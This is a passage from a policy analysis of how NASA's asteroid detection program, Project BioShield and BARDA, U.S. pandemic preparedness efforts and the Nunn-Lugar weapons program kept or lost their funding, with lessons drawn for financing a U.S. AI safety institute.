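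For fiscal 2023, NASA had expected the telescope to need $174.2 million. The White House asked for only about $50 million, and the project received $90 million after the House committee objected. The National Space Society, another advocacy group, suspected that NASA was using the telescope's money to cover overruns on larger missions, such as the one to bring back rocks from Mars.

NASA saved less than $100 million in 2023, but the inspector general reports that the shortages forced the agency to redo its plans, which raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028.

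### The proposed cuts for 2026 and 2027

In May 2025, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent, from $7.33 billion to $3.91 billion. It proposed $304.2 million for planetary defense, slightly more than the $296.7 million the program received in 2024. The program's share of the science budget would have risen from 4 to 8 percent. Most of the money, $266.3 million, was for the telescope. The rest of the program, which pays for ground-based surveys, would have lost about 7 percent of its funding.

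The administration did not protect all asteroid work. It proposed ending OSIRIS-APEX, a mission to send a spacecraft already in flight to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. Planetary defense researchers wanted the results, but NASA paid for the mission from a different part of its budget.

Congress gave the telescope more than the White House had requested. The House committee had matched the request of $266.3 million, according to AGU (2025), an association of earth and space scientists. The final law provided $300 million, along with $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). The same law allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on CAISI, so the telescope got at least 30 times as much. If the ground surveys received what the White House requested, the whole program got about $338 million. Congress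 also set a minimum that NASA must spend on each of its science divisions, which makes it harder for the administration to withhold the money.

The White House again proposed cutting NASA's science budget for fiscal 2027. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, put the cut at $3.4 billion, or 46 percent. The amount requested for planetary defense is not available, though NASA had projected the year before that the line would need $346.3 million in 2027. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, told a congressional panel that the new budget still supported NEO Surveyor, according to R&D World.

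The House Appropriations Committee again rejected the deepest cuts. SpacePolicyOnline reported that the committee offered at least $283.7 million for the telescope and $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX. The telescope's minimum is below its 2026 funding and the $305.5 million that NASA had projected for 2027. But Congress had provided some of the money early, so funding for 2026 and 2027 together would come to at least $583.7 million, slightly more than the $571.8 million in NASA's earlier plan. The Senate committee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA, and its published summary doesn't mention planetary defense.

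Funding will be harder to sustain after the telescope is finished. NASA projects that the program's budget will fall to $81 million in 2028. Some of that drop is natural, because the telescope will need less money once it is built. But the inspector general warned that the projected budgets would not cover another mission, such as a spacecraft that could quickly inspect an asteroid on course for Earth.

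The program has done well on two of the three tests of survival, money and aim. NASA is still trying to find the objects that Congress specified in 2005. The organization is weaker than its budget suggests. In May 2025, the coordination office had one full-time civil servant and enough part-time help to bring its staff to the equivalent of about three people, who were responsible for 42 tasks in NASA's planetary defense strategy. The office had asked for more senior posts in 2023 but had received none by January 2025.

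### What helped the program

Because the target was countable, auditors could measure NASA's progress. In 2020, the inspector general recommended that NASA seek enough money to complete the survey. NASA agreed and committed to funding the telescope in fiscal 2023. In 2022, Congress told NASA to give the telescope priority and to report every year until it had found 90 percent of the objects. The inspector general's 2025 audit used the target as a model of a well-written goal, though NASA had missed it by half. The same strategy also contained a weaker goal, to increase NASA's contributions to international cooperation, which officials could claim to have met after doing very little.

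A target like this also limits dilution. An asteroid is either in the catalog or not, so an official can't relabel an existing project as asteroid detection the way a laboratory might relabel its work as "trustworthy AI".

The 2020 deadline had less effect and carried no penalty, and for the first five years NASA spent far less than the survey needed. But once the deadline passed, supporters of the survey could say that NASA had failed to do what the law required, which is a stronger complaint than saying it should do more.

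The program gained supporters because building its hardware creates jobs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California manages the telescope. The Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah and BAE Systems are building parts of it, and SpaceX has a contract of about $100 million for the launch and related services. Because these organizations do the work, the equivalent of three full-time employees can oversee about $300 million a year. CAISI's work depends much more on its own employees, so fewer companies and members of Congress would lose anything if its budget shrank.

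Visible events kept the subject in the news, even if they didn't directly raise the budget. In January 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a chance of more than 1 percent of hitting Earth in 2032, then all but ruled out an impact a month later. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* describes a House hearing soon afterwards where members discussed both the telescope and the proposed cuts. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by the inspector general, six in ten Americans called monitoring dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA. Such support doesn't help a program much by itself, because voters rarely reward preparedness, but it does make the program awkward to attack.

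Nobody outside NASA had much reason to attack asteroid detection. Its rivals were inside the agency, where many scientists preferred missions that explore the solar system to ones that provide a public service. The National Academies concluded in 2019 that planetary defense was at a disadvantage when it competed with exploration for the same money. An internal NASA study reached a similar conclusion in 2023, but the agency never released it because officials expected NASA's leaders to object.

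This is an argument for a separate budget line. While asteroid detection shared a budget with the rest of planetary research, it competed with exploration for money. Getting its own line helped, but NASA's treatment of the telescope from 2021 to 2023 shows that a separate line only partly protects funding when the agency wants to spend the money elsewhere.

### Was it just cheap and popular?

In 2009, the program probably survived because almost everyone likes NASA and cutting $3.7 million would have saved little.

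Planetary defense did far better than most NASA programs in the 2026 request, and low cost doesn't explain why. The White House proposed canceling several missions that were much cheaper than the telescope, such as New Horizons, a probe beyond Pluto for which Congress later provided $10 million. Those missions shared NASA's appeal too. The request therefore allows a comparison that the AI cases don't, between programs in the same agency, under the same officials, in the same year.

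The White House made another exception for Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan that has nothing to do with preventing a disaster. It wanted to raise spending on the mission from $360.0 million to $494.1 million. Like NEO Surveyor, Dragonfly was an expensive spacecraft under construction, and canceling it would have wasted the money already spent. That may have protected NEO Surveyor as much as its purpose did. The administration also wanted to drop DAVINCI and VERITAS, two planned missions to Venus that were less far along.

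NASA's popularity better explains what Congress did. Kiraly, who lobbies for the Planetary Society, credits a campaign in which supporters sent nearly 85,000 messages defending space science in general. Congress restored almost all the science funding, leaving a cut of only 1 percent. The telescope's extra $33.7 million was a small part of that funding. The House committee's 2027 bill is more selective and would cut planetary science by less than 2 percent but earth science by 38 percent. However, planetary science includes many missions that don't protect anyone.

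The program refutes the claim that only a broad label can secure money. Its name, legal purpose and main target all concern a threat from space, and both a hostile White House and Congress supported it. But it doesn't show that the threat alone was enough, because funding grew when asteroid detection also supported plans for astronaut missions or provided work for a Maryland laboratory.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

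Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of a given size strike Earth and how many they have yet to find. They can also follow an asteroid for a few weeks and rule out an impact for the next century, as they did with 2024 YR4. AI researchers cannot make comparable estimates or predictions. RAND's assessment gave no likelihood for an AI catastrophe, and nobody knows how many dangerous abilities a future model might have, so nobody can say what share of them testers have found. Researchers also learn little about next year's model when this year's model passes a test.

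Advocates could still give an AI program a numerical target, such as testing 90 percent of the most advanced models before release. An auditor could check it, and Congress could use it to justify a budget. But the target would measure how much testing an institute did rather than how much danger it removed, since the institute could test every model and miss the same flaw in all of them. The public can tell from NASA's percentage, by contrast, how much of the known kind of risk remains unexamined.

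Planetary defense also never faced organized opposition, since contractors profit from looking for asteroids and no industry profits from the asteroids themselves. An AI developer, by contrast, can lose a great deal if a government test delays a model. Britain's AISI has avoided this conflict partly because it can't block a release. An AI institute that could block releases should expect organized opposition.

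Delay also matters less in asteroid detection than in AI safety research. The chance of a major impact hardly changes from one year to the next, so NASA probably caused no harm by doing little in the five years after 2005. AI systems changed a great deal in the two and a half years that CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million.

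## Pandemic preparedness in the United States

Covid-19 tested political support for American programs against pandemics and biological weapons. Support for planetary defense has had no such test, because no large asteroid has hit Earth since NASA began its search. Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004 out of fear of terrorism, still has its funding after Covid-19. A $65 billion plan that the White House announced during the pandemic made almost no progress in Congress, and the White House office responsible for pandemic policy had no staff for about a year.

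### Ten years of money in one law

After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the government wanted drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies had little reason to make them, because a new anthrax treatment might cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and the government would be almost the only customer.

President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003 to guarantee that customer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that the health department can agree to buy a product up to ten years before it expects delivery. The contract fixes a quantity and a price, so a company knows the minimum it will earn if it succeeds. The department can pay up to half of the total early, as the company reaches agreed milestones.

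A ten-year promise to buy is not very credible when the buyer's budget lasts one year, so Congress used an advance appropriation, which provides money for future fiscal years. The Project BioShield Act only authorized the spending, and the money came from a separate spending law for the Department of Homeland Security, which set aside $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the health department could commit $3.418 billion of this by the end of fiscal 2008, and the rest was for the following five years. This split kept one administration from committing all the money.

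Opponents of an annual program can end it by blocking one year's money. BioShield needed no renewals over its decade of funding, so its opponents had to pass a law to take money away. An annual program with a 90 percent chance of renewal each year, as in the earlier illustration, has only a 39 percent chance of getting through the nine renewals it needs to last ten years.

That was useful because fear of terrorism was likely to fade. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that legislators might stop funding BioShield because there had been no attacks of this kind since 2001. They would also have gained little from voting for it every year, since voters rarely reward preparedness, as Healy and Malhotra found.

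### What Congress took back

Congress can cancel or redirect money it has appropriated in advance. Between 2004 and 2013, it did so with $2.291 billion of BioShield's money, or 41 percent. Most of that went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006. BARDA manages BioShield's contracts and also pays for earlier work on products that aren't ready for a BioShield contract.

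| Use of the advance appropriation | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying countermeasures through BioShield | 3,302 | 59% |
| Developing countermeasures at BARDA | 1,825 | 33% |
| Basic research on biodefense and infectious diseases | 304 | 5% |
| Pandemic influenza | 137 | 2% |
| Canceled | 25 | Less than 1% |

The effective loss was less than 41 percent, because the money that went to BARDA also paid for work on defenses against these weapons. About 92 percent of the original sum therefore went to the original aim, though a third of it paid for development instead of guaranteed purchases. Companies that had counted on those purchases had reason to complain.

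The health department spent the money slowly, which made it easier for Congress to take. Its first contract, in November 2004, was an $879 million deal with VaxGen for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The department canceled it two years later, after VaxGen missed a milestone. Over the decade, the department committed an average of $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million Congress had expected. Appropriators could then fund BARDA from the unspent balance instead of finding new money. The Congressional Research Service warned that a longer advance appropriation might tempt future Congresses to take even more.

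The rules on what BioShield can buy probably protected it from dilution better than its advance funding did. The health department can use the money only against an agent that the Department of Homeland Security has judged dangerous enough "to affect national security", such as smallpox or nerve gas, so the officials who spend the money can't widen its purpose on their own. The list of threats has grown to 17, and planned purchases for 2027 include treatments for opioids and drug-resistant infections, which are everyday medical problems as well as possible weapons. But officials still have to connect each purchase to a named threat.

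### After the advance ran out

BioShield's ten-year advance funding ended in 2013, and Congress switched to annual appropriations. It gave BioShield $255 million for 2014, less than half of what it had authorized. But it also began funding BARDA directly, with $415 million. Together the two programs received $670 million, more than the $559 million a year the advance had provided for both.

The table combines the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2014 with later ones from the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025) and ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the health department that includes BARDA. The last row comes from the House bill, published by the U.S. Congress.

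| Fiscal year | BioShield ($ million) | BARDA ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 255 | 415 |
| 2022 | 780 | Not available |
| 2023 | 820 | 950 |
| 2024 | 825 | 1,015 |
| 2025 | 825 | 1,015 |
| 2026 | 850 | 1,050 |
| 2027, White House request | 725 | 760 |
| 2027, House committee | 880 | 1,060 |

From 2014 to 2026, the combined budget nearly tripled, or roughly doubled after inflation. The White House has tried to reverse some of this growth. Its 2027 request would cut BioShield by 15 percent and BARDA by 28 percent. The request lists only $654 million for BARDA, but it moves another $106 million for salaries to a different line. For 2026, the White House requested $2.83 billion for all of ASPR, and Congress provided $3.69 billion, more than either chamber had first proposed.

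The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 health bill on June 9, 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by December 3. The committee rejected the cuts to BioShield and BARDA and proposed slightly more funding for both than they had.

BioShield and BARDA pass all three tests of survival, but their budgets may still be too small for the job. Health agencies estimated that BARDA would need $33.2 billion over three years, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. At 2026 levels it would get $5.3 billion, or 16 percent of that. (That is about $1.8 billion a year, so it must include more than the BARDA line in the table.) ASPR (2026) also says that the national stockpile's budget hasn't kept pace with the cost of what the stockpile needs to hold. Agencies have an interest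 in high estimates, but the gap is very wide.

### A $65 billion plan

The White House published the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan on September 3, 2021, when Covid-19 had killed about 650,000 Americans. The plan would have cost $65.3 billion over about ten years, nearly 12 times BioShield's advance appropriation. Bloomberg Law's *White House Unveils $65 Billion Plan to Combat New Pandemics* (2021) reported that officials compared the plan to the Apollo program and said its purpose was to protect against "potentially catastrophic" biological threats. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, said that a pandemic worse than Covid-19 could well come within a decade. The largest share, $24.2 billion, was for vaccines. The rest was for treatments, tests, early warning systems, safer laboratories and other measures.

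The plan was clearly framed around catastrophe. The sum changed several times:

1. In spring 2021, President Biden's American Jobs Plan proposed $30 billion over four years, according to NY1 (2021).
2. In September, the White House more than doubled the total to $65.3 billion but asked Congress for only $15 billion to $20 billion to start. It wanted this in a $3.5 trillion bill that Democrats hoped to pass without Republican votes.
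3. In November, the House passed a smaller version of that bill, with less for pandemics than the White House wanted. It failed in the Senate because Democrats had no votes to spare and Senator Joe Manchin opposed it.
4. In March 2022, the president's budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years, and Congress did not provide it.
5. In August 2022, Democrats passed what they could save of the bill as the Inflation Reduction Act, which did not fund the plan.

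By then, Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) reported progress on parts of the plan that September, so agencies did some of the work with money they already had. But annual budget increases were much smaller than the plan's total. BARDA's increase for fiscal 2024 was $65 million, a thousandth of that total.

Congress refused the money while people were still dying, partly because preparedness had to compete with childcare, climate policy and health insurance in the same bill. Supporters of those programs could see what they would gain. When Democratic leaders had to shrink the bill, few voters were likely to object to cutting money for laboratories that didn't exist yet. Because Democrats planned to pass the bill alone, Republicans had no reason to defend any part of it.

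Earlier pandemic spending may also have made a new request harder to get approved. Congress had already approved trillions of dollars in relief, and Republicans could argue that plenty of it was left. They were still arguing this in 2024, when the spending package that raised BARDA's budget also took back $4.3 billion of Covid-19 money that Republicans called "unnecessary" (Axios, 2024). Some of the cuts were likely to fall on tracing infections and sequencing viruses, which would be useful in the next pandemic.

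Covid-19 also differed from the attacks of 2001 in whom people blamed. After 2001, both parties could blame a foreign enemy and buy vaccines against that enemy's weapons. Some politicians blamed China for Covid-19, but Democrats and Republicans also blamed each other's leaders for the deaths, the closed schools and the lost jobs. Six days after publishing the plan, Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or regular testing. A Republican legislator fighting that rule was unlikely to vote for another $65 billion to prepare for pandemics.

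### An office without staff

After Covid-19, Congress established the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022 to coordinate the many agencies that deal with outbreaks. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general, and the White House called it permanent, according to MeriTalk.

The office lasted less than two years in its original form. TIME reported that more than half of its 18 staff were leaving by the time President Trump took office in January 2025. Think Global Health found that all of them had left by the end of June and that the administration had not moved to appoint a director, despite its legal duty to maintain the office.

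Several outlets reported that the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker would lead the White House pandemic response office, including the National Law Review in *Trump Administration Names New Head of White House Pandemic Response Office* (2025). Think Global Health is more convincing because it addressed those reports directly and explained that Parker had a different job at the National Security Council. He resigned in July.

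In July 2026, with an Ebola outbreak growing in Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner in charge of the office. She was its only official, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three other councils shared the preparedness work. But former officials cited overdue rules for research that could make germs more dangerous as an example of what had gone wrong. Trump ordered the rules in 2025, with deadlines of up to 180 days, and they still weren't finished more than a year later. One former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

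The office passes the test of organization in law but not in practice. A law can require an office to exist, but the president decides who works there, and few people outside the government lose income when nobody does. A law like H.R. 9363 may therefore not be enough to protect CAISI, because an administration that disliked CAISI's work could still leave its jobs empty.

### When the predicted disaster arrives

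Before 2020, politicians could support pandemic preparedness without deciding when to close schools or whether to require vaccines. A Republican president proposed BioShield, and in 2013 a Republican House and a Democratic Senate renewed it. During Covid-19, officials had to make those decisions, and afterwards many people heard "preparedness" as a promise to repeat what officials had done. In its statement to NOTUS, the White House connected its preparedness policy to lessons from "the damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates".

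Vaccines based on mRNA contain genetic instructions that teach the body to recognize a virus, and scientists can adapt them quickly to a new one. BARDA helped pay for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 during Trump's first term. In August 2025, during his second term, the health department announced that it would wind down 22 of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, but most vaccine scientists disagreed.

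The canceled projects were worth about half of BARDA's annual budget, although contracts like these usually run for several years. The budget did not fall, and BARDA still wants vaccines based on technologies that "can rapidly pivot to address any identified threat", as ASPR put it in the 2027 request. That adaptability is the main attraction of mRNA, so by canceling the projects, officials gave up one of the most promising ways to achieve BARDA's aim. An advance appropriation would not have prevented this, because the health department chooses the contracts.

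The dispute was still going on a year later, in July 2026, when a Senate committee questioned the nominees to lead ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Much of the discussion was about vaccines, including mRNA vaccines, according to EY's *Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee confirmation hearing* (2026).

However, not every part of the subject is divided along party lines. The House committee approved its 2027 health bill 34 to 28, in what the Clinical Research Forum described as a party-line vote, but the parties' summaries suggest that they disagreed mainly about other issues. The House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), written by the Republican majority, lists a $105 million increase for medical countermeasures. In *Labor, Health and Human Services,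 and Education, and Related Agencies*, the committee's Democrats objected that ASPR as a whole would lose $44 million. Both were right, and neither party wanted voters to think it was cutting biodefense. The mRNA decision may therefore have had more to do with Kennedy than with his party.

An AI disaster could divide politicians in a similar way. They might agree now that the government should test for dangerous systems, but after a disaster they would argue about who let it happen and whether the emergency measures went too far.

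### Security, public health and medical innovation

The 2027 budget allows a comparison of programs that the same officials review in the same year under different labels. The figures for 2026 and for the 2027 request come from ASPR and are adjusted for salaries that the White House would move to another budget line.

| Program | Main label | 2026 ($ million) | White House request ($ million) | House committee ($ million) |
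|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | Security | 850 | 725 | 880 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Security and public health | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Pandemic influenza | Public health | 308 | 308 | 313 |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | Public health | 240 | 0 | About 3 |

Security programs fared best in the House bill. R&D World reported that the committee would raise funding for BioShield and the stockpile but cut $237 million from hospital preparedness, almost all of that program's budget. The hospital program might have lost its money whatever it was called, though, because the administration wants states to do more of the work of preparing hospitals for emergencies.

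The security label gave programs much less protection from the White House, which proposed cutting BioShield but not pandemic influenza funding. A focus on medical innovation did not protect programs either. The request would cut $555 million from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds ambitious medical research, according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026). The House committee proposed $1.5 billion for the agency.

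The largest increase in ASPR's request was for "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense", which would grow from $10 million to $327 million. Almost all of the new money would pay for a reserve of ingredients for essential medicines and for making more drugs in the United States. A pandemic could interrupt drug supplies, so the reserve is relevant to preparedness. But ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* justifies it mainly by the need to depend less on foreign suppliers and bring back manufacturing jobs. Dilution can evidently happen even under an alarming name. Taken alone, the increase also gives a misleadingly good picture of biodefense funding, because BARDA and BioShield would together lose $415 million.

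### Label or funding mechanism

The label does little to explain which of these programs lasted. The same administration that let the pandemic office empty out asked Congress to keep pandemic influenza funding level and to spend 30 times as much on a budget line with "pandemic" in its name. The 2021 plan and BioShield were both presented as protection against a biological catastrophe, but only BioShield received its funding.

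Advance funding better explains BioShield's survival, but only in its early years. It kept the program funded for a decade, even though the first contract failed and there was no major biological attack. After the advance funding ended, BioShield and BARDA kept growing for 12 years on annual appropriations.

By then BARDA and BioShield had regular lines in the annual budget and suppliers, both of which the plan and the office lacked. A continuing resolution kept them going, whereas the plan had no funding to continue. ASPR reports that BioShield has invested in 39 products since 2007 and that 27 of them have reached the stockpile or are in storage with their makers. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, lobbies for both budgets and asked Congress for $1.4 billion for BARDA and $1 billion for BioShield in 2027.

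The security label probably mattered most at the start. In 2003, fear of terrorism helped win the first $5.6 billion, and later Congresses mostly had to continue what already existed. It is impossible to tell how much the label contributed to that success, because the 2021 plan also cost far more and depended on a bill that only one party supported.

Ten years of advance funding might work less well for an AI institute than it did for BioShield. Advance funding suits large purchases, such as prizes for solving a technical problem or long contracts with outside laboratories. CAISI mostly needs to hire people, and NIST's AI program was already slow to spend its money in 2025. A large unspent balance would tempt appropriators to use the money elsewhere, as BioShield's did. In 2014, the Congressional Research Service suggested funding BioShield for more than one year but fewer than four as a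 compromise. That would be long enough for an AI institute to offer a specialist a job that lasts beyond the next budget negotiation.

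## The Nunn-Lugar program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons

Congress created the Nunn-Lugar program 13 years before Project BioShield. The program was harder to sell than BioShield because it spent defense money on dismantling the weapons of America's main rival, while BioShield paid American companies to protect Americans. In 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up with 30,000 nuclear warheads and 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons on its territory, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), a group that Senator Sam Nunn co-founded.

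### The plan that failed

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, went to Moscow soon afterwards and came back convinced that the United States should help Soviet leaders keep control of their weapons. His counterpart in the House, Les Aspin, wanted to send humanitarian aid.

The two men merged their ideas into a plan that would have let President George H. W. Bush spend up to $1 billion of Pentagon money on food and medicine, and on storing and dismantling weapons (Soskis 2013, *Nunn-Lugar Report*). The plan also covered converting arms factories to civilian use, cleaning up military sites, and housing and retraining missile officers.

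Aspin called the aid "defense by different means", but Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and the Senate's Republican leader, Bob Dole, objected to funding it from the defense budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. Nunn and Aspin put the plan into the annual defense bill anyway, while negotiators were reconciling the House and Senate versions. Dole and other Republicans then threatened to vote against the entire bill (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

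Democrats offered little more help. The Democrat Harris Wofford had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by campaigning on domestic needs. The White House said only that it had "no objection" to the plan. Nunn withdrew the plan on November 13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*.

### Twelve days later

On November 25, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let Bush spend up to $500 million helping the Soviets dismantle nuclear weapons. A few hours later, it voted 87 to 7 for another $200 million to fly food and medicine to Soviet cities, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported.

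| | Withdrawn on November 13 | Passed by the Senate on November 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sum | $1 billion | $700 million, in two separate votes |
| Factory conversion, cleanup and housing | Included | Left out |
| Lead sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican |
| White House | "No objection" | In favor |
| Attached to | The annual defense bill | A bill to carry out an arms treaty |

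House and Senate negotiators then reduced the sums to $400 million for weapons and $100 million for food and medicine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package*. The often-quoted $400 million is this final figure, which is lower than the one 86 senators voted for.

The food and medicine got one more vote than the weapons money did, even though many opponents had seen the first plan as foreign aid. This second vote weakens the case that the narrower purpose won the Senate over. Senators may have found it easier to approve the food once they had dealt with the weapons. But the negotiators cut the food by half and the weapons money by only a fifth, which suggests that the weapons money was easier to defend.

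Events don't explain the reversal well either. The coup took place in August and a Soviet deputy minister asked senators for help with the weapons in October, both before the first plan failed. The American economy also did not recover in the 12 days between that failure and the reversal.

The best-documented change is a briefing by Ashton Carter, who had just studied with colleagues at Harvard what could happen to the weapons if the Soviet state fell apart. The Carnegie Corporation, the foundation that had paid for the study, arranged for him to present it on November 19 to Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. Carter and the senators' aides stayed behind to draft a bill. Two days later, Carter repeated the briefing over breakfast for 16 senators. Harvard released the study the same day, as senators led by Lugar were reviving parts of the failed plan, according to the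 Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*.

Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly. But Nunn appears to have withdrawn the first plan before the Senate could vote on it, so nobody can count how many senators changed their minds. Carter and William Perry, another expert at the first briefing, recalled that some senators at the breakfast had motives besides the danger, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining. Nunn's and Lugar's staff had also been working on a similar plan before they heard from Carter. Soskis concludes that Congress might have passed a similar program without the study, though almost certainly not as fast.

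Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of narrowing the plan. Narrowing it probably helped most by making it easier for a Republican sponsor and the White House to support. Aspin had already tried calling the plan defense, and that was not enough.

The sponsors limited what the money could buy but did not play down the danger. They named their amendment the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, and Senator Joe Biden spoke of "Armageddon arsenals" in the debate. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that later criticized the program, even the firmest opponents of foreign aid saw the value of the effort. Advocates of AI safety could also ask for money for a few specific tests and say plainly what disaster the tests are meant to help prevent.

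### A slow start and a wider purpose

The 1991 law let the Pentagon take up to $400 million from its other accounts but provided no new money. The Bush administration thought the program premature and was in no hurry to transfer the funds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, the administration spent less than $30 million in the first year. By the end of 1994, the authority to spend $329 million had lapsed.

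Part of the delay was legal, because American officials needed an agreement with each new country before work could begin, and they didn't have one with Kazakhstan until December 1993. They then had to hire American contractors, because the program supplied equipment and services instead of cash. Starting in fiscal 1994, Congress gave the program its own appropriation, so it no longer depended on transfers from other military accounts.

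Meanwhile, the program's purpose broadened. Nunn and Lugar visited Russia and Ukraine in March 1992, and over the next two years Congress added most of what they had left out of the 1991 act, including factory conversion, environmental cleanup and officers' housing. Congress also paid for science centers that gave weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge abroad.

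Some of the additions served the original aim more directly than their names suggest. Perry, by then the defense secretary, explained that several former Soviet republics had laws against disbanding a military unit unless its retiring officers had somewhere to live. A housing shortage could therefore have kept a missile base open.

### What the Republican Congress cut

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 election. For fiscal 1996, the Clinton administration asked for $371 million for the Pentagon's program, and Congress provided $300 million. But Congress also gave the State and Energy Departments $103 million to continue projects that had begun under the program, so total funding was about the same as the previous year's $400 million.

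Congress was much less willing to fund the additions. It banned spending on officers' housing and refused new money for a fund that supported joint ventures between American companies and former Soviet arms makers. A year later, it banned spending on factory conversion, job retraining and environmental cleanup. It made the bans permanent in the law for fiscal 2000. Some members said the housing money should go to American veterans.

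The bans probably did little damage to the nuclear work, partly because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had already joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. Perry's argument would have been much stronger if Congress had banned the housing in 1993.

It isn't clear from the 1996 total whether any nuclear projects also lost funding. But Republicans in Congress soon supported more spending on nuclear security than the administration had requested. For fiscal 1997, Nunn, Lugar and Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, added $94 million to the Pentagon and Energy Department budgets for controlling nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and materials, although administration officials had testified that the Pentagon's program didn't need more money.

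Congress was less willing to fund the destruction of chemical weapons, although the 1991 act had named them alongside nuclear ones. House Republicans thought Russia's chemical stockpile was more of an environmental problem than a threat to Americans. In fiscal 2000 and 2001, Congress refused to pay for a plant to destroy it, then resumed funding in 2002. Congress therefore cut part of the program's core, but it spared the part that most obviously protected the United States.

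### Budgets and results

The table shows the Pentagon's share of the work. The figures up to 2004 come from the Congressional Research Service's older study, and those for 2014 to 2016 come from its report *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon program ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Up to 400, taken from other accounts |
| 1995 | 400.0 |
| 1996 | 300.0 |
| 2000 | 475.5 |
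| 2004 | 450.8 |
| 2014 | 581.5 |
| 2015 | 365.1 |
| 2016 | 358.5 |
| 2027 | Amount not available; no bill enacted by December 3, 2026 |

After inflation, the 2016 budget bought only about half of what $400 million had bought in 1992. The program still exists, and the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* lists Cooperative Threat Reduction, its name since 1993, as a separate category. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

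The Pentagon's figures leave out related work by the Energy Department, which spent about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014 on protecting nuclear materials, at first mostly in the former Soviet Union. For fiscal 2027, the department requested $2.39 billion for an account that covers nuclear nonproliferation and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Much of that account has nothing to do with Nunn-Lugar.

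By December 2009, according to figures from Lugar that Soskis reproduces, the program had dismantled or eliminated:

- 7,514 nuclear warheads
- 768 intercontinental missiles and 498 of their launch sites
- 651 missiles launched from submarines, and 32 submarines
- 155 bombers
- 960 metric tons of chemical weapons

The 7,514 warheads equal about a quarter of the 1991 arsenal, while the chemical weapons equal only 2.4 percent of the stockpile. Critics in the 1990s complained that the program had not led to the verified dismantling of a single warhead. Clinton officials replied that this had never been its purpose, since Russia insisted on dismantling its warheads itself. The warhead count therefore probably includes many that Russia removed from service with American help but that no American saw destroyed.

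How much of this would have happened without the program is also disputed. In 1995, Congress's auditors found that the equipment delivered so far had made little difference, and Russia had begun scrapping missiles before much help arrived. The administration answered that the promise of help mattered more than the early deliveries. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed in 1992 to give up their nuclear weapons, but then wavered and complained about the cost. They went ahead after the United States offered to help pay. This makes the administration's reply fairly convincing for those three countries, though it is weaker evidence about Russia.

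### Did the program subsidize Russian weapons?

The most persistent criticism was that American money let Russia spend more on new missiles. "If we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money," Representative Gerald Solomon said when the House debated the 1997 budget. In 2001, before he became defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld similarly objected that Russia should not ask for more money to dismantle weapons while it was building new ones.

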